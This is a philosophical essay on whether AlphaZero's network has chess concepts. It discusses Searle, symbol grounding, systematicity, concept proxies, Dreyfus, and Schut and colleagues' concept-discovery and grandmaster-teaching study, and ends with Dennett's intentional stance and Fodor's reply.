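A sceptic can accept that AlphaZero's activations vary with mobility, and even that this helps it win, but still deny that it has the concept of an active piece. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating at the right moment, but few people think the thermostat has the concept of heat. If AlphaZero's mobility signal is a concept, it must differ from the metal strip in some important way. Some sceptics doubt that the signal represents anything, while others accept that it does but think having a concept requires much more.

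### Symbols in a locked room

In 1999 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who cannot play chess, locked alone in a room with a book of instructions. The man receives symbols that describe chess positions but mean nothing to him. He follows the book and passes back other symbols, which are good moves. People outside would wrongly say that he understands chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess just by running a chess program. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a critical commentary, quotes the passage. Searle's target was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought its symbols could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. AlphaZero's input looks just as arbitrary, since nothing about a grid with a 1 for b1 and a 1 for g1 shows that these are knights.

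The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected in The New York Review of Books that the man in Searle's thought experiment is only the system's processor, and that the understanding is spread across the whole program and its notes. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he cannot get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system can't either.

*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) addresses the question most directly for DeepMind's programs. It begins with the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine could sound intelligent without being intelligent, so behaviour alone does not settle what is going on inside. Lyre thinks this objection applies to Deep Blue, but finds it "much less plausible" against AlphaGo, because AlphaGo learned its own way of playing.

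He seems right about AlphaGo but not about the reason. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, which a machine with a table of answers would not need to do. Learning does not rule out a table either, since a program could learn one by memorising. A better reason is that the network is too small to store a separate answer for each position. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, while the convolutions in AlphaZero's 20 blocks contain about 24 million parameters. The network could still rely on a great many local rules.

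Lyre then turns to the symbol grounding problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unexplained symbols. Similarly, an earlier DeepMind program learned the video game Breakout, in which a player uses a bat and ball to knock down a wall. A human sees a ball and a wall, but the program had never encountered either and received only patterns of pixels.

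Lyre himself gives the best reply. Grammar alone cannot link the word "tree" to trees, but a chess knight needs no such link because it refers to nothing outside the game. Its meaning is its role, which consists in how it differs from the other pieces and how the rules say it moves. ImperialViolet similarly argues against Searle that a player who replaced the pieces with numbered scraps of paper, or just imagined the numbers, would still be playing chess.

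This makes chess a poor example for Searle. The man shuffling Chinese characters lacks a link between the characters and the things they name, but the symbols in chess don't name anything outside the game. The man in the chess room still doesn't understand chess, because he doesn't grasp how the symbols' roles fit together. Mobility also lies entirely within the game, so if some state inside AlphaZero played the full role of mobility, it would not need to be connected to anything else.

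Whether any state does so is a factual question. The program around the network has the exact rules, but the network has to learn from training how a knight moves, and may learn this only approximately.

Lyre also considers a much stricter standard, from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein imagined a god creating a copy of part of England that lasts only two minutes, in which someone does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. He suggested that this person would not be calculating, because calculation belongs to a practice with a past and a future. Lyre concludes that by this standard AlphaGo does not play Go, because it has no part in the public practice of the game. He calls Wittgenstein's position radical and controversial. He thinks that AlphaGo and its successors grasp the roles of the pieces but have no further grounding, and that grounding comes in degrees.

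The social standard concerns whether AlphaZero has chess concepts as people do, as members of a community who correct one another. Meeting it can't be what distinguishes a concept from a mere signal, such as the bending of a thermostat's metal strip, unless a castaway who invents a board game and plays it alone has no concepts of its pieces. Experiments on the network can't show whether AlphaZero meets the standard, because the two-minute mathematician fails it despite having a brain exactly like a real mathematician's.

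### What gives an internal state its meaning

Another reply to the grounding objection is that a system's history can make its states about something, whether or not the system understands them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit scored her at 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Part of the answer is that the designers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have assessed people's political affiliation instead.

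Cappelen and Dever defend a form of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on humans and need adapting before they apply to AI. On this approach, the output of AlphaZero's value head counts as a forecast of a chess game's result because training repeatedly corrected it against the results of games.

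Lyre mentions a difficulty for the simple causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it. Such a state could never be mistaken, because anything that set it off would become part of its subject matter. Teleological theories avoid this by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating something even when it is wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a theory of this kind, on which a state's content depends on the relations to the world that explain how the system succeeds at tasks that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, describes a similar argument he made with Mollo that training can give language models functions that involve the world and so set a standard of correctness.

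Suppose training strengthened a pattern of activations in AlphaZero because the pattern tracked mobility and so improved the forecasts. The pattern would then have the function of indicating mobility, and it would be wrong whenever it indicated that a trapped knight was free.

But it is often unclear which function training has given a state. For example, the Leela attention head that linked f6 to a knight on d4, which can't move there, made a mistake if its function is to follow knight moves, but worked correctly if its function is to find a suitable kind of piece on a suitable kind of line. The same training could support either description.

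The problem is worse for mobility than for the value head, because training compares AlphaZero's two outputs with definite targets but never compares any inner state with mobility. The targets alone therefore cannot show that one of those states is about mobility. A similar problem arises for SmartCredit, a bank's neural network. When Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

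Even then, the state might not be a concept. A thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating temperature, and it can be wrong if someone holds a match to it, but the thermostat has no concept of temperature. Theories of content rebut the objection that AlphaZero's states are about nothing, but they do not show that AlphaZero can think with those states.

### Having more than one thought about mobility

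In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition for having concepts, called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* they can think about. A player who can think that the knight is active and that the bishop is pinned must therefore be able to think that the bishop is active and that the knight is pinned.

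Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks in 1988. They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, a property they called systematicity. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) give the example that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system of symbols explains this because it represents the first sentence as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), with separate symbols for the relation and the three people, and can rearrange the same symbols as *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*) to represent the second. A neural network need not have separate parts for Ann, Bill and introducing, so it could represent one sentence but not the other.

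Systematic behaviour alone would not meet the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A system that stored these as a list would handle them all correctly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that modern tests of neural networks usually measure only behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations.

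A grandmaster can deny that White's pieces are active, ask whether they will stay active after an exchange of queens, and explain to a pupil why a knight on the edge of the board is inactive. AlphaZero's network cannot do any of this, because it outputs only move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result. A grandmaster who takes up shogi can also still apply the idea that cramped pieces are a handicap, although the board and most of the pieces are different. DeepMind trained a separate network for shogi from random parameters, so nothing the chess network had learned about active pieces carried over.

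However, AlphaZero could have a concept without being able to express it, just as a grandmaster who loses the power of speech still has the idea of an active piece. The relevant question is whether its internal states combine, for example whether it has one state for freedom of movement that works for both knights and bishops, or several unrelated signals.

AlphaZero's design guarantees a little systematicity. A convolution applies the same parameters at every square, so in the early layers a filter that responds to a bishop shut in by its own pawns on c1 will respond the same way to one on f1. But knights and bishops have separate input planes with separate parameters, so the design does not ensure that a network that can assess one piece's freedom can also assess the other's. If the network can do both, it learned to in training, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the architecture does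 not explain it.

One response is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes to the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa the argument that a machine may use symbols for John, Mary and loving and still be unable to form every arrangement of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could build such a machine, but reply that it would need an extra rule to block the missing arrangements, whereas a network can fail to form some arrangements without such a rule.

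Other defenders of networks argue that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, or that networks can combine representations differently from symbol systems. Millière cites evidence that trained language models keep a role, such as "the one who does the introducing", partly separate from whoever fills it. These networks therefore have some, but not all, of the structure of a symbol system.

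The experimental evidence is disputed. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for instructions such as "repeat three times". Millière reports that it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and was unsystematic even on many familiar kinds of problem. So the model was not fully systematic despite being trained specifically for it, and AlphaZero had no such training. But we can't infer from either result how far AlphaZero's chess representations combine.

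### A parrot's concepts

Human experts set a very high standard for having concepts. Many philosophers and psychologists credit animals with concepts, although animals cannot explain anything to a pupil. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, draws on two such accounts. In one, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems able to combine its representations of individuals with those of what they are like. Camp also requires a concept to be independent of the stimulus, so that the animal can represent things it is not currently facing.

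Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels base their account on Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects had the same colour or the same shape, even when it had never seen the objects before. On their view, having the concept of a colour requires also representing at least one contrasting colour and two properties of another kind, such as two shapes. The shapes must be able to combine with the colours but not with each other.

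We can use these accounts to sort the sceptic's demands into two groups. To have the concept of mobility at all, a system can reasonably be required to represent mobility in a way that can be mistaken, and to combine that representation with others. It would also have to deny it in words, explain it, be conscious of it and belong to a community of players to have the concept as a human expert does. Applying the idea to shogi seems to belong in this second group too, since a person who knew only chess could still have a concept of an active piece.

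AlphaZero might meet Newen and Bartels's condition, with active and cramped pieces as the contrasting pair and safe and exposed kings as the properties of another kind. The network would need separate states for piece activity and king safety, so that it could represent active pieces with an exposed king as well as cramped pieces with a safe king.

Camp's requirement is harder to meet. AlphaZero's search covers positions that are not on the board, but the network responds only to the position it receives, unless it looks ahead within a single pass.

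### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge argues that present networks fall short even of this modest standard. He thinks they develop functional concept proxies instead. A proxy, relative to a set of tasks, is an internal structure that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. Neural networks are special because they develop their own proxies, whereas an automatic door presumably has a proxy for a person only because its designers put it there.

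Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units in it that corresponded to trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the pictures contained. The units therefore functioned partly as a concept would. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, which the network put into its pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds are, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it. He also cites an image classifier that correctly identified a panda but, after researchers added a faint pattern of noise that no human would notice, confidently classified the same picture as a gibbon.

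The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests, because a system can have some meaningless states alongside meaningful ones. Human vision produces afterimages, coloured blotches that correspond to nothing in the room, but these do not show that people have no concept of a bed.

The panda example does not transfer easily to chess either. A picture can be changed imperceptibly, but even the smallest change to a chess position adds, removes or moves a piece, which may alter who is winning. The nearest equivalent is an unfamiliar but legal position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used shuffled starting positions of this kind to test another chess network.

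Boge also stresses plasticity, people's ability to enrich a concept by connecting it to new ones. A biology student, for example, may barely recognise a word at first and gradually link it to proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed loss function can do the same. AlphaZero is such a network, and its parameters stop changing once training ends, whereas a grandmaster can read a book and think differently about bishops afterwards. But people with severe amnesia, who can no longer learn new facts, keep the concepts they already have. So plasticity may matter for acquiring concepts without being necessary for keeping them.

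Another problem with the definition is that whether something is a proxy depends on which failures count. If AlphaZero's mobility signal is only a proxy because it cannot help teach a pupil, then Alex's representation of colour is only a proxy too. Failures show that a signal is only a proxy if they are in tasks that anything with the concept could do, such as recognising a trapped piece in an unusual position. Boge does not claim to have settled the matter and mainly urges caution. He also stresses that proxies can outperform human concepts in some tasks, so AlphaZero's strength is not evidence against his view.

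### Dreyfus's expert

All these arguments contrast AlphaZero with a grandmaster who has the concept of an active piece and uses it to choose a move. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, thought this better described a competent player. In his account, beginners follow rules, such as keeping knights away from the edge, competent players analyse, and experts no longer need the rules and respond directly to the situation. His favourite example was lightning chess, in which a grandmaster has no time to analyse but still plays well. He accepted that grandmasters deliberate in slower games, but thought their deliberation rested on intuitive perception.

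If Dreyfus is right, grandmasters choose moves without using concepts, so the sceptic cannot cite concepts as a difference between them and AlphaZero. With its search switched off, AlphaZero, like Dreyfus's grandmaster, responds to a position in one step, without analysis. But this does not support the view that the two share concepts, because neither would be using any, and they could still work in completely different ways.

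Later research suggests that Dreyfus went too far. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) uses two small studies and players' own reports to argue that players deliberate consciously even in games with one minute per player. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* rejects both Dreyfus's position and the opposite extreme, that a chess player's intuition is itself rational because the player can justify the move. It concludes that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, both guided by perception.

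Dreyfus may still be right about part of the process. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), his theory and a rival one by Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy agree that experts intuitively grasp a position as a whole. A grandmaster might then see at once that White is better, and mention active pieces only when a pupil asks why. In that case the concept would have shaped the explanation more than the move, and AlphaZero's inability to explain itself would be weak evidence about whether it chooses moves as a grandmaster does.

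## The case that the network has concepts of its own

A third position is that AlphaZero has concepts, but some of them are not human concepts. On this view, a poor match between its activations and a grandmaster's ideas may only mean that it groups positions in ways no human has thought of. This would fit the finding by Lomasov and colleagues that the later layers of another chess network match human concepts less well than its early layers.

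People who hold this view often cite move 37 from the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that astonished the commentators. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had missed, though nobody has yet worked out what it was. But one surprising move is poor evidence of a concept, since the search might have found it by trying out moves. Defenders of the view need to find something in the network that applies to many positions and show that people didn't already have it.

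Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that motivate a plan and so show up over a sequence of moves rather than in a single position.

### From lines of play to a direction

The team started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates two such strong versions is probably something AlphaZero learns late. For each position they ran the tree search, which produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones, and recorded the network's activations at every step of each line. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the chosen line a higher score than a rejected one throughout:

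minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t(chosen) ≥ v · z_t(rejected) for every t ≤ T.

Here z_t is the list of activations after t moves, T is the length of the line, and v · z_t is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so v depends on few units. In practice the gap between the two scores has to be strictly positive, because otherwise the best v would always be all zeros. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best v.

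Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The first unit doesn't distinguish the lines. A weight of 1 on the second unit gives scores of 5 and 3, while a weight of −1 on the third gives −1 and −4. The third unit gives a larger gap for the same amount of weight, so the method would use it. The resulting v, a direction among the activations, is the candidate concept.

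For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off later, which gave v more inequalities to satisfy.

Even so, a direction like this is easy to find. One of the two layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 units, far more than the inequalities one position supplies. With so many weights to adjust, some combination will nearly always separate the lines. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their candidates were familiar concepts or applied to only one position. The case for new concepts therefore depends on how they filtered the candidates.

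### Teaching the concept to another network

They first required that another network, the student, could learn the concept. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For each candidate, they collected more positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one, and called these prototypes. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the most recent one that agreed with the finished network's top-rated move in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

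The students that trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they chose the finished network's move as often as versions of AlphaZero with between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They can't have memorised the answers, because the test positions were new to them.

However, these students also beat the comparison students on random positions. The prototypes may therefore generally be more instructive than ordinary positions, perhaps because they contain more strong and unexpected moves. One could better test whether each set teaches a specific concept by training a student on one concept and testing it on another. If the student improved as much on the second concept as on the first, the training was not specific to the concept.

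### Checking that the concept is new

The other filter was meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 from the human games. The inputs were no more varied for AlphaZero's games (728 directions against 730), so the difference arose inside the network.

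To score a single concept, they rebuilt v as closely as possible from a fixed number of the main directions in the human games, did the same with AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

novelty of v = squared error using human games − squared error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in a hundred candidates passed both filters.

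This score measures what is in people's games, which is different from what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it, because opponents prevent it or because it is too risky under time pressure. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, because the team derived each v from AlphaZero's games. It would not be surprising if v could be reconstructed better from those games than from human ones. The score would be more convincing if familiar concepts, extracted from the same games, usually failed the test.

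### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one published puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster who tried it chose 9 Be3, which develops a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9 Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White has taken an extra move to reach the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

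Play might continue 10...O-O 11 Nxd4 exd4 12 Qxd4 Ng4, uncovering an attack by Black's bishop on the white queen. White ignores this and takes the knight with 13 hxg4. After 13...Bxd4 14 Bxd4, White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth three points less by the usual count. Schut and colleagues explain that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White is better. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

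Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White plays the quiet queen move 21 Qd2 and, in one line, later sacrifices the b-pawn in front of its own king by advancing it. The sacrifice opens the position and gains space at a bad moment for Black.

The researchers describe the shared concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. When they computed its connections to known concepts, they found links to White's space and to recapturing. But they concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their description would fit many good plans, and a player could hardly use it to decide whether a new position is an example of the concept.

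### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four current or former world champions. They reported the participants' results anonymously, but a post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well from his work with McGrath and colleagues.

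Each player worked on three or four concepts, different from those of the other players. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and continuations for the same puzzles. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases. They gave no verbal explanations and did not tell the players which puzzles belonged together.

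| Grandmaster | Solved before learning | Solved after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. All four players improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

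Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern give a standard error of at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is not overwhelming. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. The researchers call the study preliminary and small-scale.

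### Did the players learn a concept?

The study had no control group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's solutions between the two tests. After a dozen solutions, a strong player might notice that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but suggest that elite players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They may be right, but the players had missed three-quarters of the moves in the first phase, so they had plenty of room to improve from a general hint.

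*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a stricter standard from the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie, who called a machine learner "ultra-strong" if teaching people what it has learned makes them perform better than studying on their own would. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this kind of test outside chess. It compared people who taught themselves a problem-solving strategy with people who received explanations from a language model or an expert, and concluded that the language model's explanations were not yet good enough. A similar chess study could give some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard but unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues made nearly this comparison with their student networks, though their random positions may have been easier or less instructive.

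Even with a control group, finding the right move would be only indirect evidence that a player has the concept. Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, proposes a more direct test with Hewitt and other colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). The learner predicts whether the machine's concept applies to a new position. A player who had acquired the concept behind 9 Bg5 should be able to pick out further examples from a mixed set of puzzles. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would find strong moves in several of the puzzles but couldn't tell which ones involved the concept.

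*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests another explanation, that the grandmasters already knew the ideas but calculated less well than AlphaZero. Any strong player knows that provoking a weakening pawn move can be useful. Here the queen sacrifice that helps to justify doing so comes only at move 13, and a player who misses the sacrifice has less reason to prefer 9 Bg5 to 9 Be3.

This explains the low scores in the first phase better than it explains the improvement, since nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen puzzles. The solutions might have shown the players which lines to calculate, but then the explanation becomes a version of the general hint. The explanation also fits the student networks less well, because they learned to choose the finished network's moves in a single pass. They did no tree search, so better searching can't account for their gains. They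 may have learned which kinds of move tend to work in these positions, which is closer to what a concept would provide.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other grandmasters, but researchers have reused its method of finding concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also contrasts good and bad lines of play, but it trains a second network to describe the activations with a large set of features instead of finding one direction at a time. The training separates features common to both lines from those that distinguish them. This may make it easier to find candidate concepts, but researchers would still need to test whether anyone can learn and apply them.

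*AI Finds A Way* (2026) also cites research from outside the laboratory showing that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. This is evidence that machines can teach experts something, but the players could have copied good moves without grasping the ideas behind them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that AlphaGo and AlphaZero gave people new intuitions, but that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had not yet done so. Superhuman performance alone therefore doesn't ensure that there is a concept people can learn.

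### New concepts or different weights?

Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways. They conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero has formed its own. For instance, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another of their puzzles, most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the opposite wing, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

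They also suggest that AlphaZero and people play for different purposes. AlphaZero is trained to find the best move against any reply, while a human player may choose a slightly worse move because the opponent is tired or short of time. So AlphaZero and a person may sometimes play differently even when they understand the position in the same way.

If AlphaZero mostly weighs familiar concepts differently than humans do, it is doubtful that it has concepts of its own. Two programs could both use Shannon's formula but disagree about a move because one values an extra legal move at a tenth of a pawn and the other at a fifth. That difference would not give the second program a new concept. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, as well as new knowledge, as "superhuman knowledge", so they could be right that AlphaZero has it even if every concept it uses is familiar.

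A new combination of old ideas can become a concept. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, combines the ideas of attacking and of having two targets. Players treat it as a concept because it recurs in countless positions and they can recognise it in new ones. The combination behind 9 Bg5 might be a concept in the same way, or it might be a collection of brilliant moves that share a direction in the network but little else. The student networks' results are some evidence that it recurs, and the grandmasters' scores add a little more.

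### Does a concept need words?

A direction in the network could be a concept even if nobody can describe it. Many children discover that a knight can attack two pieces at once before anyone teaches them the word "fork", and they surely have the concept by the time they are looking for chances to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default in cognitive science. Supporters of this view argue that such representations explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. This requires concepts to combine, but it doesn't obviously require a word for each one. Kim and colleagues make the related point that native speakers can speak fluently without being able to state the rules of their grammar.

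A new concept may also be hard to describe because all our words express old ones. Schut and colleagues note that any description of a discovery will make it sound like something familiar. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend inventing words for machine concepts. They consider the objection that a long enough description in ordinary language would always suffice, and reply that a short word can be combined with others to form new ones, as "house" is in "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it isn't evidence that AlphaZero has concepts of its own, because Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines have different concepts.

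Some of AlphaZero's ideas are easy to describe. Chess masters who studied its games noticed that it often advances its h-pawn to h6 to restrict the opponent's castled king, and called this the "march of the rook's pawn". Players can recognise the plan, discuss it and try it themselves.

People cannot tell which positions the concept behind 9 Bg5 covers without consulting the network. A definite output from the network is not enough to show that the concept is meaningful, because even an arbitrary quantity, such as the number of pieces on the a-file and e-file, has a definite value in every position. With a description, people could judge new positions themselves and check whether they agreed with the network. If players could do this reliably after seeing only examples, the lack of a word for the concept would hardly matter.

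Press and Golubev tested how well existing chess vocabulary can explain why a strong engine, Stockfish 18, prefers one move to another. Language models proposed yes-or-no motifs, such as whether a player has a dangerous passed pawn. A good motif should be present after the better move and absent after the worse one, including in positions the language model has not seen. It should also disappear if the player starts well but then throws the advantage away. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups of eight positions. When simply asked for motifs, the models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. A method that first built a collection of generally useful motifs raised the best average to 0.30.

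That score is still slightly below the 0.35 that a rule would average by tossing a coin for each position. Many motifs gave the same answer for a whole group of similar positions, and so scored zero when that answer was wrong. Fifteen titled players preferred the improved method's explanations in 60 per cent of comparisons, but the margin of error included an even split. The low scores might mean that ordinary chess terms don't capture what makes the engine's moves good, or only that the language models chose the wrong terms. Scoring grandmasters' explanations of the same positions would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

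## The case that standards of comparison must come first

In a 1977 review of a book by Jerry Fodor, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know for anyone playing the rival program, who could expect to bring out other pieces while attacking its queen. After 1 e4 d5 2 exd5 Qxd5 3 Nc3, for example, White has developed a knight and Black has to use a move to save the queen. Yet Dennett wrote that nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the story.

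A fourth position holds that the question of whether AlphaZero has the grandmaster's concept of an active piece has no answer until we decide what would count as having it. It starts from cases like the following. A chess program played exactly as if it thought it should get its queen out early, but a search of its code would not have found that thought. On this view, whether the program had the thought depends on whether playing that way is enough.

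Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how a program could come to bring its queen out early. The program might prefer to move its less valuable pieces and also prefer aggressive moves. Early in the game the less valuable pieces can seldom do anything aggressive, so the second preference tends to bring out the stronger ones, including the queen. Neither preference is specifically about queens or openings. AlphaZero could likewise give up pawns to free its pieces without any internal state that represents mobility, if several other tendencies happened to produce that habit together.

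### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would be far too laborious for a whole game, but it is the only way to predict a breakdown. Someone who takes the design stance predicts from the program's instructions, assuming that every part will work as intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player with goals and information, and expects it to do what such a player would do.

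Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance and treat the machine like an intelligent human. He considered this a practical choice that could not be right or wrong in itself. The same person could take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent and the physical stance as its repairman. He also thought that calling the machine's information "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" made no difference to the predictions.

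By this standard, we hardly need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because the design stance already predicts everything it does. We have much more reason to attribute them to AlphaZero's network, since nobody can predict its moves by reading its 24 million parameters. But the intentional stance gives a weak player little help in predicting a strong machine. Dennett admits that his prediction may fail if he is worse than the computer at finding the best move, and every human player is worse than AlphaZero at this.

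More specific beliefs would help, such as "it thinks active pieces are worth a pawn". To be worth ascribing, such a belief should predict moves that we wouldn't expect from strong play alone. The belief about the queen easily meets this standard because it predicts a mistake. A belief about mobility is harder to justify, because active pieces are usually good and strong players tend to have them anyway. The informative positions are those where the most active move isn't the best one or where AlphaZero makes a mistake.

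### Fodor's reply

Fodor held that beliefs are real internal states that cause behaviour. In his theory, a person believes that *p* if and only if a mental representation that means *p* plays the role of a belief in their thinking. One objection is that most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, although they have never considered the matter and presumably had no representation of it. Fodor therefore limited the theory to core cases, in which the belief plays a causal role in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

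His answer to the queen example depends on a distinction between representations and the rules for working with them. The chess program represents the position, and perhaps some rules about how pieces move. It never consults a rule about bringing the queen out early, so the theory doesn't require it to represent one. Similarly, people conclude that the streets are wet from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining" without looking up a law of logic.

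Fodor did not think that the designer's remark explained the program's play. Chandler reports that he drew a comparison with water. People used to apply the word "water" to many impure liquids, and chemists then found that H₂O was what quenched thirst. Similarly, Fodor thought, explanations in terms of beliefs work because there are internal states for them to refer to, and a remark that refers to no such state explains nothing. A system can also behave according to a rule without believing it, as planets do with Kepler's laws.

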